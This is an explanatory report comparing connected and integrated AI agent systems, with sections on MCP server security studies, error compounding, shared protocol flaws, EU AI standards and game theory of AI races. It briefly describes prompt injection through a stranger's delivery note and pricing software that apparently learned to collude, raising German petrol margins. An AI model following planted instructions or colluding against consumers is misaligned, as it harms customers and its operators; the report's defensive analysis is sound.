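Connecting AI systems gives errors and attacks more ways to spread, but combining everything into one system makes the worst failures bigger. Which danger matters more depends on what the agents are allowed to do, who checks their work, and how much of their underlying technology the connected products share.

### Content from strangers

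A language model reads its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. When the online shop's support agent looks up a lost parcel, the result may include a delivery note written by a stranger, and the model may follow instructions in the note as if they came from the shop. Every tool that passes on other people's words adds another way for this to happen. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which misleading content spread from one agent to others through their ordinary messages.

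The damage from a failure or attack depends on the affected agent's permissions. If a shop's agent can only read orders, a customer may get a wrong answer, but if it can also send refunds, the shop may lose money. The usual defence is therefore to give each agent only the permissions its job needs, and to have a person approve anything that would be hard to undo.

The tools also have to keep strangers out, because someone who gets into a server may be able to read or change what agents receive from it. Many public MCP servers do this badly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers, and 40.55% of them let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth, the login standard that MCP recommends. Most of the open servers that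 the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a customer database that a company had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could get more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers more closely and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server. All 119 were servers that let an unknown client register automatically and complete a login. This ruled out many servers behind strict corporate controls, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

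In *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Padilla (2026) tested how 414 public servers behaved in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities. About 91.8% of the servers had no OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. Both figures include servers that use a key instead, so 40.55% is a better estimate of how many are completely open. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round were gone about three days later. Many of them were probably experiments rather than business services, and neither study could include servers on companies' internal networks.

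An integrated suite has fewer entry points to protect. But its assistant still reads patients' emails and letters from other hospitals, so a stranger's text can mislead it too.

### Mistakes that travel along a chain

If a job takes ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). With 50 steps, it succeeds about 61% of the time. Both figures are correct only if the steps fail independently and nobody corrects mistakes. If a check after each step fixes four out of five mistakes, each step fails 0.2% of the time, and the ten-step job succeeds about 98% of the time.

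Mistakes can also build up when every step looks successful. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the text still answered ten factual questions. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite. The model was GPT-3.5, and a current one would surely lose less each time, but even small losses would compound over repeated rewrites.

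*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 configurations. Relative to a single agent, errors in the agents' working records multiplied by 17.2 when agents worked separately and unchecked, and by 4.4 when a central agent checked the others.

The difference in outcomes was smaller than these numbers suggest. The unchecked teams completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 46.6% for single agents, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. The error factor also didn't significantly predict a team's performance once the researchers accounted for other differences. Teams with a central checker completed 46.3% of tasks, about the same as a single agent, but took almost four times as many turns. A long chain therefore needs checks, but a team with a checker may be no better than one good agent alone.

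Whether errors spread also depends on what the agents pass to one another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that teams of agents filter out errors that arise independently, but often amplify errors when agents keep reusing each other's text. In the refund that turned 48 dollars into 4,800, a second agent that read only the first agent's message would have had no reason to object. It could have caught the mistake by looking up the original payment.

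All of this applies whether one company owns the agents or ten do, but ownership matters when someone has to find the fault. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled one agent in a team and tried to identify it by comparing each agent's inputs and outputs with those from a healthy run. Their method found the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for looking for the biggest local change. In a related test, restoring the instructions of one well-chosen agent raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, almost the healthy level of 32%.

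A single owner can do this because it can see every agent's internal steps. A2A keeps the billing agent's steps private, so the shop and the billing company would first have to agree to share records.

### A flaw that everyone shares

A flaw in a shared protocol such as MCP could affect everyone who uses it, while a flaw in one company's private connector puts only that company's customers at risk.

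Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that an error shared by all agents does much more damage than an error given to one. Teams of agents answered questions that required facts from several documents, and the researchers inserted factual errors into either every agent's input or just one agent's. When all the agents received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one did, it fell by about 2 to 4 points. The accuracy of one team, whose members all exchanged messages, dropped from 38% to 8%. The teams all used one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, and the errors were in the text, not in a protocol. But the reason for the difference should apply to other connected systems too, since agents can't correct each other if they have all received the same false information.

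How far a flaw in MCP reaches depends on where it is. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 119 public vulnerability records and confirmed 24 that concerned MCP by February 2026, most of them rated high or critical. These flaws affected individual servers, client applications and the shared software kits that developers use to build both. A flaw in one server affects the people who connect to it, while a flaw in a popular kit can end up in thousands of products that other developers build with it.

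Fixes may also arrive slowly. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and found "supply-chain monocultures", meaning many projects depend on the same few components. It classed more than half of the projects as low-value or abandoned, and an abandoned project may never install a fix. It also found that only 27.9% of clients had adopted MCP's newer way of carrying messages, although the older way was already deprecated.

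Sharma and colleagues argue that shared standards nevertheless improve security. If everyone follows the same small set of rules, researchers can audit them together, look for likely attacks and sometimes prove mathematically that a design has a certain property. Without shared standards, systems would rely on many private connectors and translation programs, each with its own flaws and few people looking for them. Sharma and colleagues cite the bridges that move assets between blockchains, which have given attackers new weaknesses to exploit.

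They don't measure this benefit, which would be hard to do. The 24 confirmed flaws may mean that MCP is unsafe, or that people are finding and reporting its problems. A private connector may have just as many flaws and no public record of them. Scrutiny is most useful for the specification and the main kits, where one repair can help everyone who installs it, and much less useful for a server that one developer wrote quickly.

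Using different suppliers also protects a customer less than it seems if those suppliers depend on the same component. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, which would then share weaknesses and biases. A hospital that buys its assistant, records search and scheduling from three companies may find that all three run on the same model. If an update makes that model misread dates, all three products will start making the same mistake at about the same time.

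### Agents that coordinate too little or too much

Agents can fail together even when each works as its owner intended. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal but choose incompatible actions, and "collusion" for agents that cooperate when they should compete.

To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers make way for an ambulance by moving right, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were old, but a more capable model still couldn't predict which side the other car was about to choose. A standard would help by fixing a convention in advance or by letting the cars announce their plans. Better connection therefore reduces this kind of failure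 if there is time to exchange a message.

AI agents can collude without communicating, although communication also lets them make deals. The best-known case involved German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. The software set prices using past prices, information about competitors and the weather. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. The programs had apparently learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable.

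Cutting the connections between companies' agents wouldn't have prevented this, because the stations post their prices publicly. Integration could have made it worse, because a single company's system setting prices for both stations wouldn't have needed to learn to collude. Agents that exchange messages might collude more easily than agents that only watch each other's prices, but most research on AI collusion is speculative or uses simple simulated markets. Messages can at least leave a record for a competition authority to read, although a record won't help much if the agents match prices without discussing them.

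Hammond and colleagues recommend that developers test agents in groups, because most now test each agent alone. A shared protocol makes it easier for companies to set up such tests with each other. The vendor of an integrated suite can test all its parts together before release, but not against agents it has never encountered.

### One supplier for a hundred hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals all use the same integrated suite, which has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. A failure would affect all 100 hospitals, for example if the vendor installed a faulty update. Each hospital could instead connect an assistant, a records search and a scheduling system from different companies. If each product also has a 1% chance of serious failure and the hospital needs all three, its own risk is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

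The suite is therefore safer for each hospital, but not necessarily for the region. Suppose ten companies compete to supply each product, and each company serves ten hospitals. A failure would then usually affect ten hospitals, and the other 90 could take their urgent patients. With the suite, there are fewer failures on average, but about once in a hundred years all 100 hospitals lose their systems on the same day.

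A shared protocol brings back part of that danger. If a flaw in the protocol has a 0.2% chance each year of stopping every product, all 100 hospitals can still fail together, though only a fifth as often as with the suite. These numbers are invented, and they assume the suite is no riskier than any one of its parts, which favors the suite. But the example shows how each hospital can make a sensible choice for itself by buying the suite, and the region can end up more exposed when they all do.

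The suite's security is also harder for outsiders to judge. Zhou and colleagues could count unprotected MCP servers, as could Padilla, because those servers answer requests from the internet. Outsiders can't see the links between a suite's assistant and its database. One competent team can design those links together, so they may be much better protected than the average MCP server, but they may not be. The hospital has to rely on the vendor's word unless its contract gives an independent auditor access. Google and Apple argue that opening their phones would weaken security, and outsiders have the same difficulty checking how secure the closed phones are.

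### Identity, permissions, records and a way to stop

A standard can include protections as well as rules for exchanging messages. Four protections would have helped with the mistaken refund: identifying whom an agent acts for, limiting what it may do, keeping records that both companies can follow, and providing a way to stop a task. These protections are at different stages of development.

| Protection | Already specified | Evidence of use | Still a proposal |
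|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A2A's Agent Card, which the agent's owner writes | No good figures | A verified link from an agent to a person or company |
| Permissions | MCP's access tokens, which can allow some actions and refuse others | OAuth on about 30% of the public servers in Zhou and colleagues' study | A standard way for agents to pass on part of their authority |
| Records | MCP's labels for tracing a request, and A2A's task history | No good figures | Incident reports that companies can send one another |
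| Stopping a task | A2A's "cancelled" state, for a single task | No good figures | Controls that let a person intervene in an agent's work, and ways to undo its actions |

Permissions have improved the most. MCP's first version, in November 2024, required no login because developers mostly ran servers on their own computers. According to Zhou and colleagues, the March 2025 version made OAuth the required method for logins over the web, and the June version required servers to check that a token was meant for them. Developers may still run a server without a login, and the large number of open servers suggests that many do so or haven't kept up with the changes.

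In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out many of the proposals in the last column. They compare an agent's identity to a car's number plate, which doesn't tell other drivers the owner's name but lets the authorities look up the owner after an accident. Similarly, a trusted third party could hold the name of the company linked to an agent and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit. The billing company would then know, before paying a refund, that an identifiable business would answer for the request.

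Some of these protections help only once most companies have adopted them. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's ID is of little use if other companies' systems can't recognise it. Human controls and ways to undo an action help even the first company that adopts them. The shop could require an employee to approve refunds above 100 dollars, or keep every refund reversible for an hour, without asking anyone else to change their software.

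Stopping a task across several companies is harder. If the shop notices that its agent is sending wrong refunds, it can ask the billing agent to cancel any open tasks. But the billing agent may already have asked a bank to move the money, and cancelling the task doesn't bring it back. A shared way to halt work would need each agent to pass the request on to every agent it has involved, and to report what it could no longer stop. It would also need rules about who may give the order, so that a stranger couldn't use it to shut down the shop. An integrated system is easier to stop because one owner can switch everything off, as long as it notices the problem and is willing to act.

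### When each design is safer

An integrated system is usually safer for an organisation that can't maintain its own connections, such as a clinic with one part-time technician. It is also usually safer for work with many dependent steps, where someone has to see inside every agent to find a mistake. These advantages depend on the vendor, which should test each update on a few customers before releasing it to the rest and let independent auditors examine the parts that customers can't see.

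Separate, connected systems are safer than one integrated system where a simultaneous failure would be much worse than several small ones, as it would be across all the hospitals in a region. This requires products that can fail independently, so they shouldn't all depend on one model or one unmaintained software kit. Each agent also needs narrow permissions, and someone has to check important results against the original data. If the connected products share a model and have broad access to one another, customers are exposed to both the extra entry points of an open system and the mass failures of an integrated one.

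A replacement also has to be ready before a system fails. Being able to change scheduling suppliers in six months doesn't help a hospital on the morning its system fails. If it has a second supplier under contract and practises the switch once a year, it can keep booking patients while the first supplier repairs the fault.

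## Can countries share AI governance standards while keeping different laws?

Countries can share standards for governing AI without adopting the same law, but so far this has done more to reduce companies' paperwork than to open foreign markets to them. Regulators face the same choice between integration and interoperability as software buyers. Integration means adopting a single law that applies in every country and changes in all of them at once, as the EU's AI Act does for 27 countries. Regulatory interoperability leaves each country with its own law and regulator. Faveri and colleagues count overlap between rules as interoperability only if it is deliberate, and say one of its purposes is to stop international companies from seeking out the most lenient regulator.

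Suppose a 40-person company in Toronto makes software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in the EU, Japan and the United States. The EU classes recruitment software as high-risk, so from December 2027 the company will have to manage risks, check its training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and run a quality management system. Japan's 2025 AI law has no approval process or fines for such a product, and the government's AI guidelines for business are voluntary. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and by October 2025 a task force was working on changes to it.

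Shared standards help this company if it can do a piece of work once and use it in all three places.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It covers who is responsible for that work, how they assess risks and effects on people, and how they monitor their systems and correct mistakes. A company that wants a certificate hires an outside auditor, who examines its records and procedures and returns for regular checks.

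The Toronto company could show the same certificate to customers in Paris, Osaka and New York. Those customers could conclude that the company had an orderly process at the time of the audit, but not that its software treats women fairly, because the standard sets no limit on bias. If the company found that its software selected women at two-thirds of the rate for men, recorded the result and had a manager accept the risk, it might well keep the certificate. The certificate also covers only the part of the business that the company submitted for audit, so customers should check that this includes the team that retrains the software.

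Governments can refer to such a standard in their own laws. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends this so that companies can follow one text while each country adds its own requirements. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system, and decided it could not. It explained to the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for.

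ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act focuses on harm to people. Under ISO's approach, a company might rate a bias problem as minor because few rejected applicants sue, even if thousands lost a fair chance at a job. ISO/IEC 42001, the most obvious candidate for a shared standard, narrows this gap by asking organisations to consider effects on individuals, but the remaining difference was enough to prevent its use as one.

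### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches parts of one framework with parts of another. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide from 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Crosswalks link it to ISO/IEC 42001 and to Japanese and Singaporean guidance. If the Toronto company has filed its bias tests under "measure", it can use a crosswalk to find which item in Japan's guidelines the same tests address.

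As with software connectors, a common reference saves work. Comparing every pair of ten frameworks takes 45 crosswalks, while using one framework as the reference and matching the others to it takes nine. This method loses some detail because two frameworks can each resemble the reference in different ways.

Crosswalks match topics rather than obligations. A voluntary guide's advice to test for bias could sit in the same row as New York City's yearly independent audit, but a company could follow the advice without meeting the legal requirement. Crosswalk coverage is also incomplete. Faveri, Shank and colleagues complained in *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (October 2025) that companies had no official crosswalk for comparing American state rules with those of other countries.

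### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

Harmonised standards have more legal force. Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The Commission requests a standard, and recognised bodies write it, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators start by assuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can also comply in its own way, but it must then show that it meets those requirements.

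In early December 2026, the AI Act had one such standard, EN 18286, which describes a quality management system for AI providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption applies to Article 17. Even if the Toronto company followed EN 18286 perfectly, it would still have to show by other means that its data, logs and human oversight comply.

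Other standards went out for comment as drafts in May 2026, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and a cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. The cybersecurity standard reached this stage eight months late, with publication planned for January 2027. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, was more than 15 months late, with publication planned for the end of May 2027. EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard is published on its planned date and then takes as long to reach the Journal, the company will have about three months to use it before its duties begin.

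The schedule was probably unrealistic from the start. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 for duties due to apply from August 2026, but a European standard takes around six years on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting this to four. The task also changed, because the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024 and the Commission replaced its request in 2025. About a dozen officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 also found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

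CEN and CENELEC responded by exceptionally allowing a draft to skip the final vote if it gets a positive result at the comment stage. The drafters then deal with any comments in the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. This saves time, but companies may gain legal protection by following a text with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

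An EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties themselves, to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the law's stated reasons are the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready.

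Systems already on the market by those dates fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers software for public authorities. The Toronto company therefore has a good reason to launch in Europe by November 2027 and put off any major redesign. Late standards could leave job applicants with weaker protection long after the deadline.

### Mutual recognition and joint tests

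Countries can also agree to accept each other's testing. Under a mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in one country tests a product against another country's rules, and the second country accepts the result. The EU has these agreements with Japan and the United States for products such as telecoms equipment. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted chemical safety data from one another's laboratories since 1981, but each government still decides which chemicals to allow.

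In 2025, Faveri and colleagues found several AI certification schemes but no mutual recognition agreements between them. Such an agreement would help the Toronto company less than being able to reuse its test results. The AI Act lets providers of hiring software assess their own compliance, so the EU doesn't require an outside certificate that a Japanese or American body could supply.

AI test results are less reliable across countries than those for a radio transmitter, which works the same way in Osaka as in Lyon. Hiring software that treats applicants evenly in New York may not do so in France, where applicants have different schools, names and career paths. New York's audit also uses American racial and ethnic categories, and European employers often don't hold such data about applicants. The countries could share the testing method, but the company would have to repeat the test on local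 applicants.

An international network of national AI institutes, launched in November 2024, brought together technical organisations from ten countries to develop shared ways of testing AI and interpreting the results. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Two laboratories can therefore disagree about a model without either making a mistake, which is a caution for anyone who wants regulators to accept foreign test scores. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The institutes test general-purpose models rather than hiring products, and a good result does not give a company the right to sell anything.

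The company's evidence is therefore worth different amounts in different places:

| Evidence | EU | Japan | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Doesn't satisfy Article 17 | Can support a claim to follow the voluntary guidelines | Doesn't replace the bias audit |
| Compliance with EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | No special legal status | No special legal status |
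| Crosswalk from NIST's framework | Helps to organise documents | Shows which records match the guidelines | Helps to organise documents |
| Independent bias audit | Can support the company's own assessment | Can reassure customers | Compulsory, within a year of use |

### NanoDefine and INSPIRE

Faveri and colleagues looked at how regulators in other fields had tried to agree on common methods. One of their cases was the EU's definition of a nanomaterial. In 2011 the Commission recommended that a material should count as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres. Separate EU laws on chemicals, biocides and medical devices all needed to identify nanomaterials, but laboratories had no validated way to do so, and different techniques could classify the same material differently.

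Suppose 60% of the particles in a powder are 50 nanometres wide and the other 40% are 500 nanometres wide. By number, most are in the range, so the powder is a nanomaterial. But a particle ten times as wide is a thousand times as heavy, so the small ones make up only 0.15% of the weight. A laboratory whose instrument is more sensitive to weight than to number could easily misclassify the powder.

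To solve this, the EU funded NanoDefine, a project with 29 partners from 11 countries. The partners evaluated more than 40 measurement techniques, wrote 23 standard procedures and built a software tool that recommends a method for each material. They designed the tool so that they could add techniques and change the definition. When the Commission revised its definition in 2022, the partners' methods could be adapted instead of replaced, and the Commission cited the project.

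The EU's INSPIRE directive of 2007 met more difficulties. It required member states to publish environmental maps and measurements in compatible form, so that the countries along a river could combine their data. It covered 34 themes and relied on specifications written for data that seldom change. By 2023, more than 95% of the required datasets were available online, and shared river data had improved flood forecasting along the Rhine. But the specifications suited neither live sensors nor machine learning. The Netherlands had to build costly connections for its air-quality monitors, and Spain spent €48 million converting its land records, which then worked poorly with modern cloud systems. Greece and Italy kept one set of data for the EU and another for their own use.

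*Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) concludes that NanoDefine succeeded because its partners planned for change. That probably helped, but their job was also much easier because they had to answer only one technical question, while 27 governments had to rebuild old databases under INSPIRE during a financial crisis. INSPIRE was also too loose in places. Much of its technical guidance was voluntary, and 35% of its datasets on rivers and other waters were out of date. The directive locked in file formats, which age quickly, but did too little to make countries keep their data current.

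An AI law could avoid this by setting the duty and leaving the method open to revision. For instance, it could require the Toronto company to test for bias every year, following a separate procedure that experts update.

### A common format for reporting risk

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*. They want each AI system to come with a "manifest", a file that software can read and that lists the system's purpose, data sources, test results, energy use and known limitations. Countries would agree on the format but keep their own limits. Part of a manifest for the hiring software might look like this:

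```json
{
  "purpose": "ranking job applicants",
  "bias_metrics": {
    "disparate_impact_ratio": 0.67,
    "equal_opportunity_ratio": 1.0
  },
  "regulatory_alignment": {
    "eu_ai_act_risk_tier": "high_risk"
  }
}
```

The two bias figures can both be correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the job's requirements. The software selects half of the qualified people in each group, 30 men and 20 women, and nobody else. The selection rate is 20% for women and 30% for men, a ratio of 0.67. But a qualified woman has the same 50% chance as a qualified man, a ratio of 1. With these applicants, the software can't bring both ratios to 1 unless it also selects people who don't meet the requirements.

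This software would pass a standard that required only the second measure, but it might fail one that required only the first. Choosing between the measures is a political decision about what equal treatment means, and critics of technical standards worry that engineers will make it in a document that few voters or legislators read. Wasi and colleagues would have companies report which measure they chose and why, so that each country can apply its own law. This avoids part of the problem, but someone still has to decide which measures are compulsory.

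The EU has some safeguards. The Commission checks whether a standard gives the protection the law requires, and member states and the European Parliament can object after it appears in the Official Journal. But the Commission says it isn't allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. If the AI Act doesn't specify which kind of fairness it requires, the people who draft the standard may end up deciding.

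It is hard to find out who writes the EU's AI standards, because the drafters' online platform names only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The European Commission answered with a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, also leads the group that wrote EN 18286. These facts weaken the complaint, but counting participants doesn't show who has the time to write the text. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness.

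Taking part also costs money. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is a small part. A large AI company could spend that on one or two employees. Wasi and colleagues accept that standards can shut out small firms, but argue that conflicting national rules already cost those firms relatively more. This is probably true of the Toronto company, which can't send anyone to years of meetings but would rather prepare one file than three. It will still be at a disadvantage if larger competitors write tests that suit their own products.

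A more serious danger is certifying paperwork instead of safety, and Wasi and colleagues themselves warn of "compliance theater". A digital signature on a manifest can prove that nobody has altered the results, but not that the test was fair. The Toronto company could test its software on 1,000 applications it knows the software handles well, and sign an accurate report. Wasi and colleagues would let independent auditors repeat the test on the same data, but this would give the same flattering result. They also propose spot-checking the live system and withdrawing certificates when real results get worse, which would help much more.

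Wasi and colleagues haven't tested whether a manifest would lower costs or reduce harm. Their main precedent, the EU's data protection law, also supports their case less than they suggest. Many companies use the security standard ISO 27001 to organise their compliance with that law, but a certificate doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply. A shared manifest format would still be worth having if it helped regulators compare products and they didn't treat a completed manifest as proof that a system is safe.

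### Bargaining power for smaller countries

In *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*, Donahoe and Komaitis (2026) argue that standards can help countries that are too small to build the most capable AI models. They define sovereignty as the ability to choose, adapt and leave. In their view, a government that can't move its health or welfare systems to another supplier at a reasonable cost depends on that supplier, regardless of its laws. They advise governments to demand open interfaces and portable data when they buy AI, to pay for open-source software that connects models, and to form "interoperability blocs" with similar countries.

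The argument for blocs is mostly about market size. Suppose meeting a new standard would cost an AI company $12 million, and each of five countries would bring it $5 million in profit before that cost. The company wouldn't meet the standard for one country alone, but if all five adopt it, the company earns $25 million for the same $12 million. The countries can keep different laws as long as they all impose this requirement.

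However, the bloc's members have to act together. If the company threatens to withhold its best model, each government will be tempted to grant an exemption so that its own hospitals don't have to wait, and the others then lose their leverage. Even a large market may not be enough to make a company comply. The EU has 27 countries and binding law, and Apple still chose to keep its new Siri off European iPhones.

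Open interfaces also help a government switch suppliers only if it has a suitable alternative. Donahoe and Komaitis accept that the training of the most advanced models may stay concentrated in a few places, and recommend that governments focus on the layers they can control, such as logging, evaluation and human oversight. This is sensible advice, but a ministry that can connect its welfare system to any of three foreign models still depends on foreign suppliers, and all three could raise their prices or come under the same export ban.

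Small countries may also have little influence over the standards they adopt. Donahoe and Komaitis warn that governments without interoperable standards import models with foreign assumptions about risk and responsibility. Standards can contain such assumptions too, as the two measures of fairness show. A country that can't afford to send experts to the drafting meetings might do better to share a delegation with its neighbours. It could also adopt reporting formats and test methods while setting the limits in its own law.

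## Do shared standards make conflict between rivals less likely?

Shared standards make conflict between AI rivals less likely mainly when they help each side check what the other is doing. Standards that only let rivals' products work together seem to have little effect, and governments sometimes have disputes over them. Conflict here means anything from a reckless race between companies to a war between states.

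### How standards are supposed to build trust

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, worries that countries competing for AI companies will speed up development without supervising it properly. International standards could counter this in several ways. Standards bodies give opposing sides a regular place to meet and reconcile their views. A common definition or measurement gives them something to build on later, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did for the stricter Montreal Protocol. If a laboratory publicly commits to a specific standard, its rivals learn something about how it works without seeing its secrets, which Cihon calls partial openness.

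Supporters of interoperability can also argue that if a country can connect its own models to the same tools and networks as everyone else, it has less reason to fear that a rival will own the whole system. It may then feel less pressure to gain control first.

Cihon acknowledges that the market won't produce the standards that matter most for a race. Companies adopt product standards because customers want them, but customers rarely ask how carefully a laboratory runs its basic research. Standards also make AI cheaper to build and sell, which could speed up the race, though Cihon argues that enforced safety standards and greater trust among developers could offset this.

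Whether shared standards make conflict less likely depends on which standards people write. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) observes that almost everyone agrees standards are important for the safety of the most advanced AI, but that it is often unclear what they mean by "standards" or which type they need. Two simple games show why the type matters.

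### Agreeing on a protocol

Suppose the United States and China each have a protocol for AI agents. Both would gain from using the same protocol, and each would gain a little more if that protocol were its own. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China uses the American protocol | China uses the Chinese protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses the American protocol** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
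| **US uses the Chinese protocol** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the two rivals can't communicate, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its own protocol 60% of the time. They then choose the same one only 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and each expects a payoff of 1.2. Agreeing on either protocol would give each at least 2, and tossing a coin to decide which one both use would give each an average of 2.5.

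A standards body is very useful when two countries both want a common protocol. They may argue for years about whose to use, but once they agree, a country that switches alone gets nothing, so neither has a reason to cheat and they don't need inspectors.

### Slowing down a race

Now suppose that each country can develop its most powerful AI slowly, with proper testing, or race ahead without it.

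| | China goes slowly | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by racing. It gets 4 rather than 3 if China goes slowly, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by going slowly. Promising to go slowly doesn't solve the problem, because each would gain by secretly breaking the promise. These payoffs would be the same if all their agents used MCP.

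Detection does change them. Suppose that when one country races alone, the other notices with probability *q*, early enough to race too. The country that broke the agreement then gets 1 if its rival notices and 4 if not, so it expects

4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*

Cheating is worth less than 3 once the chance of detection, *q*, is above one third. At a 50% chance, for example, it is worth 2.5, so a country that expects its rival to go slowly does better by going slowly as well.

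Mutual racing is still stable. A country that goes slowly while its rival races gets 0 if it doesn't notice and 1 if it notices in time, so its expected payoff is *q*, compared with 1 from racing at once. Each side therefore needs some confidence that the other will go slowly. With these payoffs, going slowly is better if the chance that the rival will do so is above (1 − *q*) ÷ 2*q*. That chance has to be above 50% when *q* is 50%, but only above 12.5% when *q* is 80%. Better detection therefore makes restraint possible and reduces the trust it requires.

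A bigger prize makes restraint harder. If a country believes that the first to build very powerful AI will dominate the others, it might value racing alone at 10 instead of 4. Detection would then have to succeed more than 78% of the time to make restraint the better choice.

False alarms also make it harder. Suppose that even if both sides keep the agreement, there is a 10% chance that a misleading signal sets them racing. Going slowly is then worth 2.8 instead of 3, and *q* has to be above 40%.

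These payoffs are invented, and real governments don't know theirs. But the game shows what a useful standard would contain. It would define racing, perhaps by the computing power used to train a model, and specify how to measure this, what evidence each side must show, and how soon.

Cihon mentions nuclear test bans as a case where early technical agreement led to further agreement, and they fit this pattern well. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which can be hard to tell apart from earthquakes, because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Both sides went on testing underground for decades.

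AI training is harder to monitor than a bomb test. From the outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering ordinary questions, so inspectors would probably need access to the chips or the company's records. That access could expose trade and military secrets, which gives both sides a reason to refuse it.

### Telegraph cables in war

The telegraph is an early test of whether a shared communications standard helps prevent conflict. Before 1865, clerks at European borders often had to write out a telegram and hand it to the next country's operators. That year, twenty countries agreed on common rules in the International Telegraph Convention. Faveri and colleagues consider this a success because the countries acted before incompatible systems became entrenched.

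The International Telegraph Convention of 1865 was a success for telegrams, but it did little for peace. Austria, Prussia and Italy all signed it, and a little over a year later Austria was at war with the other two. In 1870, Prussia fought France, which had hosted the conference. The convention wasn't meant to prevent wars, but this history is a reason to doubt that a common protocol would make rivals peaceful.

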